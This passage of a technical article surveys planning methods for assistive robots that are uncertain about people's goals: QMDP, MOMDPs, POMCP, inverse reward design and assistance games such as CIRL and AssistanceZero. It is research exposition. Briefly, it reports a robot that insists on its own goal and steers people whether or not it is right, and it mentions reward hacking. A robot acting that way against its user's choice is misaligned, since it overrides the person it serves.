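Each Q_θ comes from an ordinary MDP, so the robot never has to plan over beliefs.

This is enough to make a robot hedge. Suppose the user wants one of two objects, both 30 centimetres ahead of the robot's hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead brings the hand 9.3 centimetres closer to both. Moving 10 centimetres towards the left object brings it 10 centimetres closer to that one and 7.3 closer to the other. If the two objects are equally likely, going straight ahead is better on average (9.3 against 8.6), and it remains the better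 of these two moves until the robot is about 73 percent sure that the user wants the left object. Because the robot averages the values of actions rather than the positions of the goals, it doesn't end up reaching for the empty space between the objects.

QMDP goes wrong when the robot must give up reward to get information. Suppose the mug robot can also stand still for a moment, with a penalty of 0.05. QMDP assumes that θ will be known afterwards whatever the robot does, so it values standing still at 1.25 − 0.05 = 1.20 and edging towards the laptop at 1.25 − 0.1 = 1.15, and the robot stands still. As long as the owner does nothing, the belief stays at 0.25 and the robot keeps standing still. Edging towards the laptop would have taught it something about θ, but it never does this because the penalty is 0.05 larger.

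Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, argue that this flaw matters little in *shared autonomy*, where a user steers a robot with a joystick and the robot adds its own assistance. The user is moving the joystick anyway, so the robot keeps getting information without having to act to obtain it. They also suspect that a robot that opposed users in order to learn from them would be frustrating.

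In their system, θ is the object the user wants. The robot infers it with a maximum-entropy model of the user's joystick movements and deliberately ignores the arm's actual path. Otherwise the robot could drift towards a canteen and become certain that the user wanted it, using its own drift as evidence. To compute each Q_θ, the system assumes that the user will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish the task.

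Ten people with robotics experience used the hindsight optimization system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They also used a more conventional system, which predicts a single goal and blends in help as it becomes more confident. People finished faster with hindsight optimization (F(1,9) = 12.98, p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (F(1,9) = 7.76, p = 0.021).

But users didn't like hindsight optimization more. On a seven-point scale from preferring blending (1) to preferring hindsight optimization (7), the average was 2.9. When asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. Neither result was statistically significant, and with only ten users, it remains uncertain which system people prefer. Users had noticed that they were faster with hindsight optimization, but some still preferred blending. One complained that the robot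 seemed to have a mind of its own. Those who liked hindsight optimization let it do most of the work and nudged it now and then, while those who preferred blending often fought it.

It seems to me a mistake to blame the belief for this.

The robot had a distribution over which object the user wanted, but none over how the user wanted to reach it or how much control they wanted to keep. A POMDP can only account for uncertainty about what its designers put in the hidden state. The comparison was also a little unfair to blending, because the blending system based its confidence on the distance to the nearest object and so gave no help at the start of a reach. A longer paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018), extends the method to people and robots working side by side. It reports less idle time for users and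 fewer collisions than with methods that predict one goal first.

### A few kinds of people

Another way to make planning manageable is to keep the hidden part of the state small. In a *mixed-observability* model, or MOMDP, the robot tracks the visible part of the state directly and keeps a belief only over the rest. If the only hidden fact is which of four kinds of person the robot is working with, the belief is four probabilities. Solvers can then plan over beliefs properly, which includes choosing actions mainly for the information they provide.

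Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, justify the small number by observing that people working in teams tend to follow only a few high-level strategies. Their method finds the types from recorded sequences of human and robot actions:

1. It guesses a table of transition probabilities for each type, saying which action tends to follow which.
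2. It assigns each recorded sequence to the type that makes it most probable.
3. It recalculates the tables from the assigned sequences, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
4. It runs inverse reinforcement learning on each group to get a reward function for that type.

To choose the number of types, they tried every number from two to ten and scored each by how well it fitted the data, minus a penalty for complexity. With ten possible actions, each extra type adds 90 parameters, so it is worth including only if it improves the fit a lot.

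*Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested the approach on an industrial robot that held a box while a person refinished its surface. People differ in where they want the box and how they want it tilted. Demonstrations from 15 people produced four types of preference, and pairing each type with each of 726 visible box positions gave 2,904 states. SARSOP, an approximate solver that plans only for a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach, computed the policy.

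Thirty-six other people then did the task by directing the robot by voice, with a policy based on an expert's hand-written rewards, and with the learned policy. The analysis included 30 of these people. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions with the learned policy than with voice control (p < 0.01), but this is unsurprising because the voice-controlled robot waited for commands. The comparison with the expert's policy is more informative. People found the learned policy more responsive (p = 0.01), perhaps because the expert had grouped people by where the box ended up, while the algorithm used the whole sequence of actions.

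The average time was 102.8 seconds with the learned policy, 107.4 with voice control and 111.4 with the expert's rewards, but the differences were not significant. Times varied much less with the learned policy, which had a standard deviation of 8 seconds, compared with 33 for voice control. When the researchers later compared times by standing position, voice control was faster where a few obvious movements were enough, and the learned policy was faster in two of the other three positions. People who directed the robot quickly also tended to prefer directing it.

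### Finding out whether someone will change their mind

A later study, *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), included in the hidden state how willing the person was to follow the robot's lead. Each person has an *adaptability* α, which is the probability that they switch to the robot's goal when it differs from their own. Otherwise they keep their own goal. With five values of α, two goals and 52 visible states, the model has 520 states.

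The task was to clear two bottles off a table using a joystick. The robot's reward was 11 for taking the bottle it considered better and 10 for the other, with a penalty of up to 0.32 for each step on which it visibly disagreed with the person. If we ignore discounting and assume that the robot's direction is clear, the penalties outweigh the extra point only when the disagreement lasts more than three steps. A person with α = 0.5 takes two steps on average to switch to the robot's choice, so the robot gains by insisting, but a person with α = 0.25 takes four, so the robot does better to give in.

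The robot doesn't know α, so disagreeing with the person is also a way to learn about it. If the person pushes back, low values of α become more likely and the robot complies. If the person goes along, the robot carries on. QMDP would assign no value to the information gained by disagreeing.

Fifty-one people took part, each with one of three robots. With the adaptive robot, nine of 16 people ended up at the robot's bottle on the last of three trials. With a robot that helped people reach their own goal, only two of 17 changed goals at any point. The third robot always went for its own bottle, so it got the highest score by design. People trusted the adaptive robot more than the third robot (p = 0.010), and there was no significant difference in trust between the adaptive robot and the helpful one.

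The trust result has a confound. The experimenters told people in the adaptive and helpful groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs, but the paper mentions no such warning for the stubborn group. Surprise could therefore explain some of the stubborn group's distrust. Groups of 16 and 17 are also too small to show that people trusted the adaptive and helpful robots equally.

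A more basic objection is that this robot isn't trying to satisfy the person's preference. The experimenters let each participant choose a bottle and then declared the other one better. This is a reasonable stand-in for cases where the robot knows something the person doesn't, such as that one bottle is too heavy to lift. But the robot would steer people just as effectively if it were wrong about which bottle was better, because its reward treats that as known and it is uncertain only about the person's goal and adaptability.

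### Sampling possible futures

When there are too many hypotheses for a MOMDP solver, the robot can plan by simulation. POMCP, a widely used algorithm for this, draws one hypothesis from the belief, simulates a person with that preference, and tries a sequence of robot actions. It repeats this many times, building a tree of actions and observations and spending more simulations on the branches that have produced good results. The robot then takes the first action with the best average result. Within the tree, the robot can base its actions only on what it would have observed, so unlike QMDP, POMCP doesn't assume that θ will become known.

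*Incorporating Human Path Preferences in Robot Navigation with Minimal Interventions* (Peltzer, Asmar and colleagues, 2023) applies POMCP to a robot that knows neither a person's intended goal nor which way round the obstacles they want it to go. The robot needs to infer both together. If the goal is up and to the left but the person wants the robot to pass an obstacle on the right, a robot that considers only goals will take the first "go right" as evidence against the correct goal. In the paper's simulations, such a robot became confident in the wrong goal and often couldn't recover in time.

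The number of joint hypotheses grows very quickly. Peltzer and colleagues divide the free space into regions and describe a path preference as the neighbouring region the person would enter next from each region. With eight regions, three neighbours each and ten goals, there are 3⁸ × 10 = 65,610 combinations. To avoid considering them all, they assume that a direction from the person gives information only about the goal and the preference in the robot's current region. Each update then considers only 3 × 10 = 30 combinations.

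A run counted as successful if the robot reached the goal within 30 steps and always moved between regions the way the person preferred. The table gives success rates on the simplest map.

| Robot | Input every step | Every 10 steps | Every 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what it is told | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Infers the goal only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Infers goal and path | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
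| Infers both, defers to input when unsure | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Obedience works best when someone is steering constantly, and inference helps when they aren't. The success rates are low, partly because the simulated person was noisy. The robots were tested on only six problems, with 50 runs on each. The obedient robot's rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests that it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on each problem. The ranking therefore has less evidence behind it than 300 runs would normally provide. No people took part, and the researchers wrote the path preferences themselves.

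This system also loses one of the main benefits of planning with a belief. In its simulated futures, the person never says anything more, so the robot has no reason to wait for a direction or prompt one. This is the opposite of QMDP's assumption that the robot is about to learn everything about θ. Even with future directions left out, computing the first action took between 0.5 and 2.8 seconds, depending on the map.

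### Showing the belief in the motion

In all these systems, the user can't see what the robot believes, and hedging makes this worse. When the robot hand moves straight ahead between two objects, its motion fits both equally well, so even if the robot has already guessed the user's goal, the user can't tell and keeps steering.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot choose movements that give its guess away. If θ* is the goal it considers most likely, the *legibility* of a movement a is

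$$L(a) = \log P(a \mid \theta^{*}) - \log \max_{\theta \neq \theta^{*}} P(a \mid \theta)$$

P is the Boltzmann model that the robot uses to interpret the user, applied here to the robot's own movement. In the example with two objects, going straight ahead scores zero, and heading for the left object scores 2.75β if reward is measured in centimetres of progress. The robot maximizes progress towards θ* plus λ times legibility. It also takes more control from the user as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal.

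Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation with two goals close together. The simulation paused halfway through each trial, and they had to say which goal the robot had inferred. They were right 54 percent of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than guessing, and 96 percent with λ = 5. Raising λ to 10 increased this to 99 percent, but some people found the robot too assertive.

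Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. With legible motion, they used 27 percent less control effort (p = 0.004) and rated the robot more intuitive, at 8.25 out of 10 against 5.08. Each reach took 12 percent longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm took a less direct path to make its goal clear.

This looks like a good trade for someone who finds a joystick tiring. But the motion shows only the robot's top guess, so a robot that is 60 percent sure can look much like one that is 95 percent sure, apart from how much control it takes. Liu and colleagues also didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion might help people notice the mistake sooner, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot might instead push its wrong guess harder and be more difficult to override. It is also easy to be clear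 with two boxes, since the robot has only one alternative to rule out.

### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

So far the robot has been uncertain about a user, but it can apply the same reasoning to a reward function that a designer wrote for it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and make sure it works in those. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the same reward can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. They therefore treat the written reward as an observation about the intended one.

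The human model here is a model of the designer. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts the assumption, designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by their true standards in the training environment. In the notation used here, with θ̃ for the written reward and θ for the intended one,

$$P(\tilde{\theta} \mid \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R(\xi;\theta) \mid \xi \text{ from planning with } \tilde{\theta} \text{ in training}]\big)$$

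This is another case of reward-rational choice. The designer's options are all the rewards they could have written, and each maps to the behaviour it would have produced in training.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a yard with paving and grass, and writes a reward of −1 per metre of paving and −3 per metre of grass. The yard has no ice, so the designer leaves its weight at zero. In winter the robot has to choose between 20 metres of paving and a shortcut across 8 metres of ice. If it takes the reward literally, the paving scores −20 and the ice scores 0, so it crosses the ice.

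Inverse reward design instead treats the zero weight on ice in the code as no evidence of what the designer thinks of ice. No route in the yard crossed any ice, so every reward the designer might have written would have led to zero metres of it. The likelihood is therefore the same whatever the designer thinks of ice, and the robot's belief about ice stays at its prior. The weight on grass does provide evidence, because it changed what the robot did in the yard and the designer could see the result.

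Say the prior puts equal probability on ice costing 0, 1 or 5 per metre.

| True cost of ice per metre | Ice route | Paved route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 1 | −8 | −20 |
| 5 | −40 | −20 |
| Average | −16 | −20 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward still crosses the ice, so uncertainty alone doesn't make it careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add *risk-averse* planning. If the robot compares the routes by their worst cases, −40 for the ice and −20 for the paving, it takes the paving. Their experiments suggest that this can reduce both the side effects of badly specified rewards and reward hacking, where a machine scores well in ways its designer didn't intend.

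There are several ways to define the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) mentions taking the worst case for each state or for each whole trajectory, and comparing rewards with those of a baseline. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar surfaces, and the robot knows that one has a reward of −5 and the other 0, but not which is which. The worst case for the whole trajectory is −5. Taking the worst case for each state separately gives −10, which can't happen because only one surface has the negative reward.

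In the ice example, caution lowers the average reward by 4, from −16 to −20. That seems reasonable to avoid the risk of losing 40. Caution is harder to defend when there is no familiar alternative. If the delivery is worth 30 and the only route crosses the ice, going is worth 14 on average, but the worst case is −10, so the cautious robot stays at home. A household robot meets unfamiliar objects all the time, and one that avoided them all would be safe but not very useful.

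Planning for the worst case also ignores how probable each hypothesis is. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the penalty for crossing ice is 100 per metre, that hypothesis alone can determine the plan. In practice the robot finds its worst case among sampled reward functions, so the number of samples can unintentionally affect how cautious it is. A hundred samples would include the extreme hypothesis about 10 percent of the time, and 5,000 would include it more than 99 percent of the time.

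One remedy is to give the robot more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as observations, which reduces the burden on designers and improves the robot's performance. If one of those environments had contained ice, the designer would have had to decide how much to penalize crossing it. The robot could also ask before it sets out. In the ice example with both routes available, a reliable answer would raise the expected reward from −16 to about −9.3, so asking is worthwhile if it lowers the reward by less than 6.7. The worst-case planner would gain even more, 10.7 on average, because it could use the ice whenever the ice was fine.

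## Fourth view: treat assistance as a game between person and robot

A robot that plans with a fixed human model treats its owner as part of the environment. The model can predict how the owner reacts when the arm edges towards the laptop, but it doesn't account for the owner behaving differently because the robot is learning from them. People often change their behaviour when someone is learning from them. For example, someone showing a child how to tie a shoelace makes larger loops and ties them more slowly than they need to.

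Suppose the mug robot watches its owner carry an empty mug. Nothing can spill, so the short route is best even for a cautious owner, who would lose 0.2 by going around the laptop. If owners ignore the robot, cautious and hurried owners both take the short route and the robot learns nothing. It still puts the probability that its owner is cautious at 0.25, so it carries the next full mug over the laptop, which is worth 0 to a cautious owner. But a cautious owner who knows the robot is watching can take the detour with the empty mug, lose 0.2, and get the route they want for the full one, which is worth 2. A hurried owner has no reason to do this. If the robot expects owners to think this way, it can infer from either route which kind of owner it has, and the average reward rises from 0.75 to 1.2.

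In an *assistance game*, the person chooses actions knowing that the robot will interpret them, and the robot interprets them knowing that the person chose them partly to inform it.

### From hidden goals to a shared reward

The first version of this view did not model how the person reasons. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues defined a *hidden-goal MDP*, in which a person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The person and the assistant take turns acting, and the assistant sees every action but never the goal. The definition includes the person's policy, which is the probability of each action given each goal. The policy doesn't have to be good.

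Fern and colleagues proved that planning the best help is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect. The hard cases in their proof are strange ones in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. For the more limited assistant mentioned earlier, which only suggests actions, they proved that a simple one-step rule does worse than an assistant that knows the goal by no more, on average, than the entropy of the goal distribution. With 1,024 equally likely folders, that limit is about ten missed chances to help. Their assistants saved users a good deal of work in tests on two computer games and the folder-finding task, none of which involved a robot.

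Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a player. Their game, often shortened to CIRL, consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Here S is the set of physical states, A^H and A^R are the actions of the human and the robot, Θ is the set of possible preferences, and P₀ is the starting distribution over states and preferences. T, R and γ mean the same as in an MDP, except that T and R now depend on both players' actions. Play goes as follows:

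1. Chance draws a starting state and a θ from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ.
2. Both players see the current state and choose actions.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and see what the other did.
4. The state changes, and play returns to step 2.

A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total

$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

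The robot's objective is always to maximize the person's reward, and learning about θ helps it do this better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own, so that after watching people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself.

### Teaching that nobody asked for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that teaching by the person and learning by the robot can both follow from the shared reward, even though the definition requires neither. In their example, the person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person's θ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

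A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, this person would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes its user is working alone concludes that θ is below 0.5, averages over that range to get 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own turn, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

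Once the robot expects this, it interprets "one of each" as consistent with a range of preferences. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects one.

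Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated a robot that learned a map's rewards by watching a demonstration. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator that considered what the robot would infer visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot had significantly less regret after this second kind of demonstration. However, the demonstrator was a program that fully knew the robot's learning algorithm, and few robot owners have that knowledge.

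### Why not learn first and help afterwards?

A designer could avoid the game by having the robot estimate θ in one phase and act on the estimate in the next. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others with showing that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than a robot that learns the reward separately in this way.

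For example, suppose the mug robot's owner is on a phone call and can't answer questions yet. A robot that must finish learning before it helps has to wait. One that can learn while helping can fetch the mug, fill it and bring it to the edge of the desk, because both kinds of owner want that. It can then leave the choice of route until the call ends. If the owner has moved the laptop by then, the robot doesn't need to ask. REVOIR's choice between asking and acting, described earlier, was a one-step version of this problem.

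These are good arguments against separating the phases, but a robot can do all of this without a game if it plans with its whole belief and a fixed model of its owner. The game also models why the owner might change their behaviour, so its added benefits depend on whether people do change it.

### Making the game small enough to solve

Problems with two players who know different things are usually much harder than POMDPs, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, the only hidden information is θ, which the person learns at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the game into a POMDP for one imaginary coordinator. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so it gives the person a rule with an action for every possible preference, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup", and gives the robot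 a single action.

The coordinator's hidden state is the physical state plus θ. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the physical state and its belief b(θ), and the person's action depends only on those and θ. As in an ordinary POMDP, the robot can discard its history and keep b(θ).

The difficulty is the number of rules. With |A^H| human actions and |Θ| preferences, there are |A^H|^|Θ| rules, and the coordinator can pair each one with any robot action. For six recipes and three actions per player, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 choices at every step.

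Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed the rules from the search. The planner works backwards from the last step, so when it considers a human action it already knows how the robot will respond later. The person knows θ and can therefore work out the value of each action exactly:

$$Q_H(x,\theta,a^H)=\sum_{x'}T(x'\mid x,a^H,a^R)\,V_{a^H}(x',\theta)$$

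Here x is the physical state, and V with the subscript a^H is the value of the robot's remaining plan after the person takes that action. A rational person picks the action with the highest Q_H, so the planner can discard every other rule without losing the best solution. This leaves 3 choices per step instead of 2,187. The planner can also model the person as Boltzmann-rational, or as anyone else whose choices depend only on Q_H.

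In a cooking task with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.31 seconds. The same idea also improved approximate solvers on problems larger than these, including one with about 10¹⁰ states. Even that problem is finite, though, whereas a robot arm's positions and preference weights are continuous.

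The solutions also contained unexpected signalling. In one version, a sandwich needs two slices of bread and one portion of meat, and soup needs one slice of bread, one portion of meat and two tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A person who wants soup makes tomatoes, the only ingredient the sandwich doesn't use. A person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have made tomatoes.

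This pair always made the right recipe, while a robot and person following the ordinary inverse reinforcement learning solution failed up to half the time. In another simulation with four recipes, robots trained for the game succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with people who signalled, even noisy ones. When people acted as if alone, the same robots succeeded about 70 percent of the time with rational people and about 40 percent with noisy ones. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some encouraging signs that people do signal to a robot.

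### A limit on what literal inference can learn

A robot that assumes its owner is acting alone can get stuck in a way that the owner can't fix by behaving more carefully. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) analyses this problem using a person and a robot who build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third and the robot places the fourth. The person wants either the "side shape", which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or the "L", which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block scores 1 and each wrong one scores -1.

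Suppose the person places a block at the side. A *literal* robot asks how likely this is from someone who chooses the best placement without thinking about the robot. For the side shape it is the only good placement, so its probability is 1. For the L, the side and the top are equally good, so its probability is one half. If the robot's prior belief in the side shape is b, Bayes' rule gives

$$b' = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b)\times \tfrac12} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

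With b = 0.25, the robot's new belief that the person wants the side shape is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The robot should place its block at the side only if that belief is above one half, so it puts the block on top and builds the L. If the person instead places their own block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the L and completes it. A person who wants the side shape can't get it with either move.

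The same happens for every b below one third. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. At lower values of β, the literal robot learns even less. The limit exists because everything that suits one goal also suits the other, so no action is evidence for the side shape alone.

In the general version, suppose an action is best for both goals, the true goal has k best actions, and the rival has m, including all k of the first. The belief then can't rise above

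$$\frac{m\,b(\theta^{*})}{m\,b(\theta^{*})+k\,b(\theta')}$$

where θ* is the true goal and θ′ the rival. If m and k are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action.

### How deliberate signalling removes the limit

Lazarski and Fisac remove the limit by adding two steps to the robot's reasoning. The robot first models a person who chooses actions knowing how a literal robot would react. It then interprets the real person's action as if this modeled person had chosen it. Researchers call such a person *pedagogic* and a robot that expects one *pragmatic*.

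Suppose b = 0.25 and the imagined literal robot is slightly noisy, with a rationality coefficient of 1. After a side placement, it assigns probability 0.4 to the side shape, so it places its own block at the side about 40 percent of the time. After a top placement, it is certain of the L and puts its block on top only 12 percent of the time. The imagined person can use these probabilities to calculate the expected reward of each placement.

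| Person wants | Place at the side | Place on top |
|---|---|---|
| Side shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the L was indifferent when working alone, but now prefers the top because a side placement might confuse the robot. A side placement therefore signals the side shape. If people follow these preferences perfectly, the pragmatic robot's belief in the side shape after a side placement goes from 0.25 to 1, and it builds the correct shape.

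This reasoning reaches the best possible result in one step only if the game is *action-separable*, meaning that each goal has best actions that no other goal shares, and that signaling the goal doesn't lower the pair's reward below what they would get if the robot had known the goal from the start. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of the reasoning then gives an optimal pair of policies for the rest of the game. The computation grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player.

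The block task satisfies both conditions. The empty mug task doesn't, because the signal carries a penalty of 0.2, and the office supplies task doesn't, because the person gives up a little on their own turn. The first condition also requires at least as many human actions as goals. A person who has only an off switch can distinguish just two goals, so they couldn't distinguish the eight weights of the coffee task in one step. Lazarski and Fisac leave to future work the games in which several goals share a signal.

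The result also depends heavily on the condition "follow these preferences perfectly". With β = 1, a side placement raises the pragmatic robot's belief only to 0.40, about the same as the literal limit. The belief passes one half at a β of about 1.7 and reaches 0.86 at β = 5. A robot that starts out more confident is harder to persuade. If b = 0.01, a person who wants the L gains only 0.017 by choosing the top, and β would have to be around 270 before a side placement persuaded the robot. A theorem about the limit of perfect rationality gives little evidence about whether people notice differences that small.

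People may not need to calculate anything, though. Lazarski and Fisac suggest that the convention could work as a *focal point*, a solution people converge on because it stands out, like meeting at noon when nobody has named a time. "Side means the side shape" is an easy rule to guess. Their evidence for this empirical claim is one computed example with no people or physical robot.

### When people don't signal

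Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: interpreting a teacher literally, or interpreting a literal person as a teacher. They proved that the second is never better than the first. Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that expect them. From the highest shared reward to the lowest, with ties possible, the pairs rank as follows:

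1. H₁ with R₁
2. H₁ with R₀
3. H₀ with R₀
4. H₀ with R₁

The proof compares each pair with the next. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so it does at least as well with H₁ as R₀ does. H₁, the pedagogic person, adapts to R₀, the literal robot, so H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does. R₀ is the best response to H₀. The result holds for any game with a shared reward.

In the block task with b = 0.25, the average rewards are:

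| Person | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Signals deliberately | 1.5 | 2 |
| Acts as if alone | 1.5 | 1.25 |

The literal robot always builds the L here, so it is right for three people in four, whatever they do. The pragmatic robot builds the side shape for everyone who wants it. But if someone who wants the L happens to place a block at the side, the pragmatic robot treats this as a signal and builds the wrong shape. With these numbers, the pragmatic robot does better as long as more than a third of people signal. If b is above one third, both robots choose the same placements.

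To find out how real people behave, Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty online participants moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or worth −2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants only had to score points, while in the other they also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. Those teaching a learner tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles, which a person working alone has no reason to do.

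The pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just scoring points than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theorem predicts. Even with teachers, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though the difference wasn't significant. This is surprising, because the pragmatic robot used a model from cognitive science with parameters chosen to match these demonstrations.

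Milli and Dragan looked for the reason and found that the pedagogic model described only 70 percent of the teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix of teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to about 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so the teachers must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too. A mixture model predicted people's behaviour much better, but giving it to the robot didn't improve the robot's guesses about their rewards.

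Milli and Dragan also showed that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer preferences worse. Their small example has two kinds of people and one action that both kinds take. The first model gives every action the right probability. The second predicts worse because it overstates how often one kind takes the shared action. But that kind is twice as common in the data, while the robot assigns both kinds equal prior probability. The second model's error happens to offset this wrong prior, so it is better at identifying which kind a person is.

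Lazarski and Fisac reply that accuracy isn't the only thing to judge a robot by. A pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does, so the person has more control over the result even if the robot's model of them is wrong. This seems right for the block task. A person who wanted the L and accidentally got the side shape can put the block on top next time. A person facing the literal robot with b = 0.25 has no placement to try next, however many times they play from that position. (Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot "corrigible" for this reason. Whether uncertainty makes robots accept correction more generally, including being switched off, is a separate question.)

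But this reply doesn't account for the grid experiment, where the pragmatic robot's stronger reactions brought no measurable benefit, even with people who were trying to teach. Participants gave their demonstrations before the learner used them, so they couldn't see its mistakes and adjust. Nobody has shown with a physical robot that people given that chance would learn to use the extra control.

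### AssistanceZero

All these games are tiny, and until recently most researchers assumed that larger ones were too hard to solve. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Whenever either of them places or breaks a block, the score rises by 1 if the change brings the structure closer to the plan and falls by 1 if it takes the structure further away.

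Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of the person and trained the assistant to respond to it. With the model fixed, the game is a POMDP, a result they credit to Shah and others. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it receives. The PPO assistant built essentially nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it mainly learned to stop placing blocks. The reward also depended on what the simulated person did, which made it hard to tell whether the assistant's own actions had helped. With extra rewards for the assistant's own correct blocks and other adjustments, the PPO assistant built 7 percent of the house.

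AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the rules and the score. An assistant can't compute the score because it depends on the hidden plan, and it can't compute the next state because that depends on the person. The new network therefore has four outputs:

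- which action looks best
- how much reward to expect from here on
- which type of block the plan has at each location
- what the person will do next

The search uses the last two outputs to simulate possible futures. Training then moves the first output towards the actions the search favoured, and the second towards the rewards that actually followed. The third output serves as the belief b(θ), though it gives separate probabilities for each location in the grid rather than one probability for each complete house.

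A simulated person working alone used 200 place-and-break actions to complete 71 percent of the house. With AssistanceZero, the person used 158 and the pair completed 80 percent, including 27 percentage points built by the assistant. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage over PPO came from better training rather than from searching while building.

The model used to simulate the person matters a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human expert helping, and compared eight models of human behaviour. Models that only maximized reward predicted people's behaviour badly and built much faster than people do. Models that imitated the recordings predicted it well but built more slowly than people do, because small errors accumulated. The most useful models combined imitation with search.

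Using that combined model in place of a person, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict what a person would do next without seeing the plan, much as a code-completion tool does. The second started from the first and then learned to copy the human expert.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
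|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 240 | 2% |
| Copies a human expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

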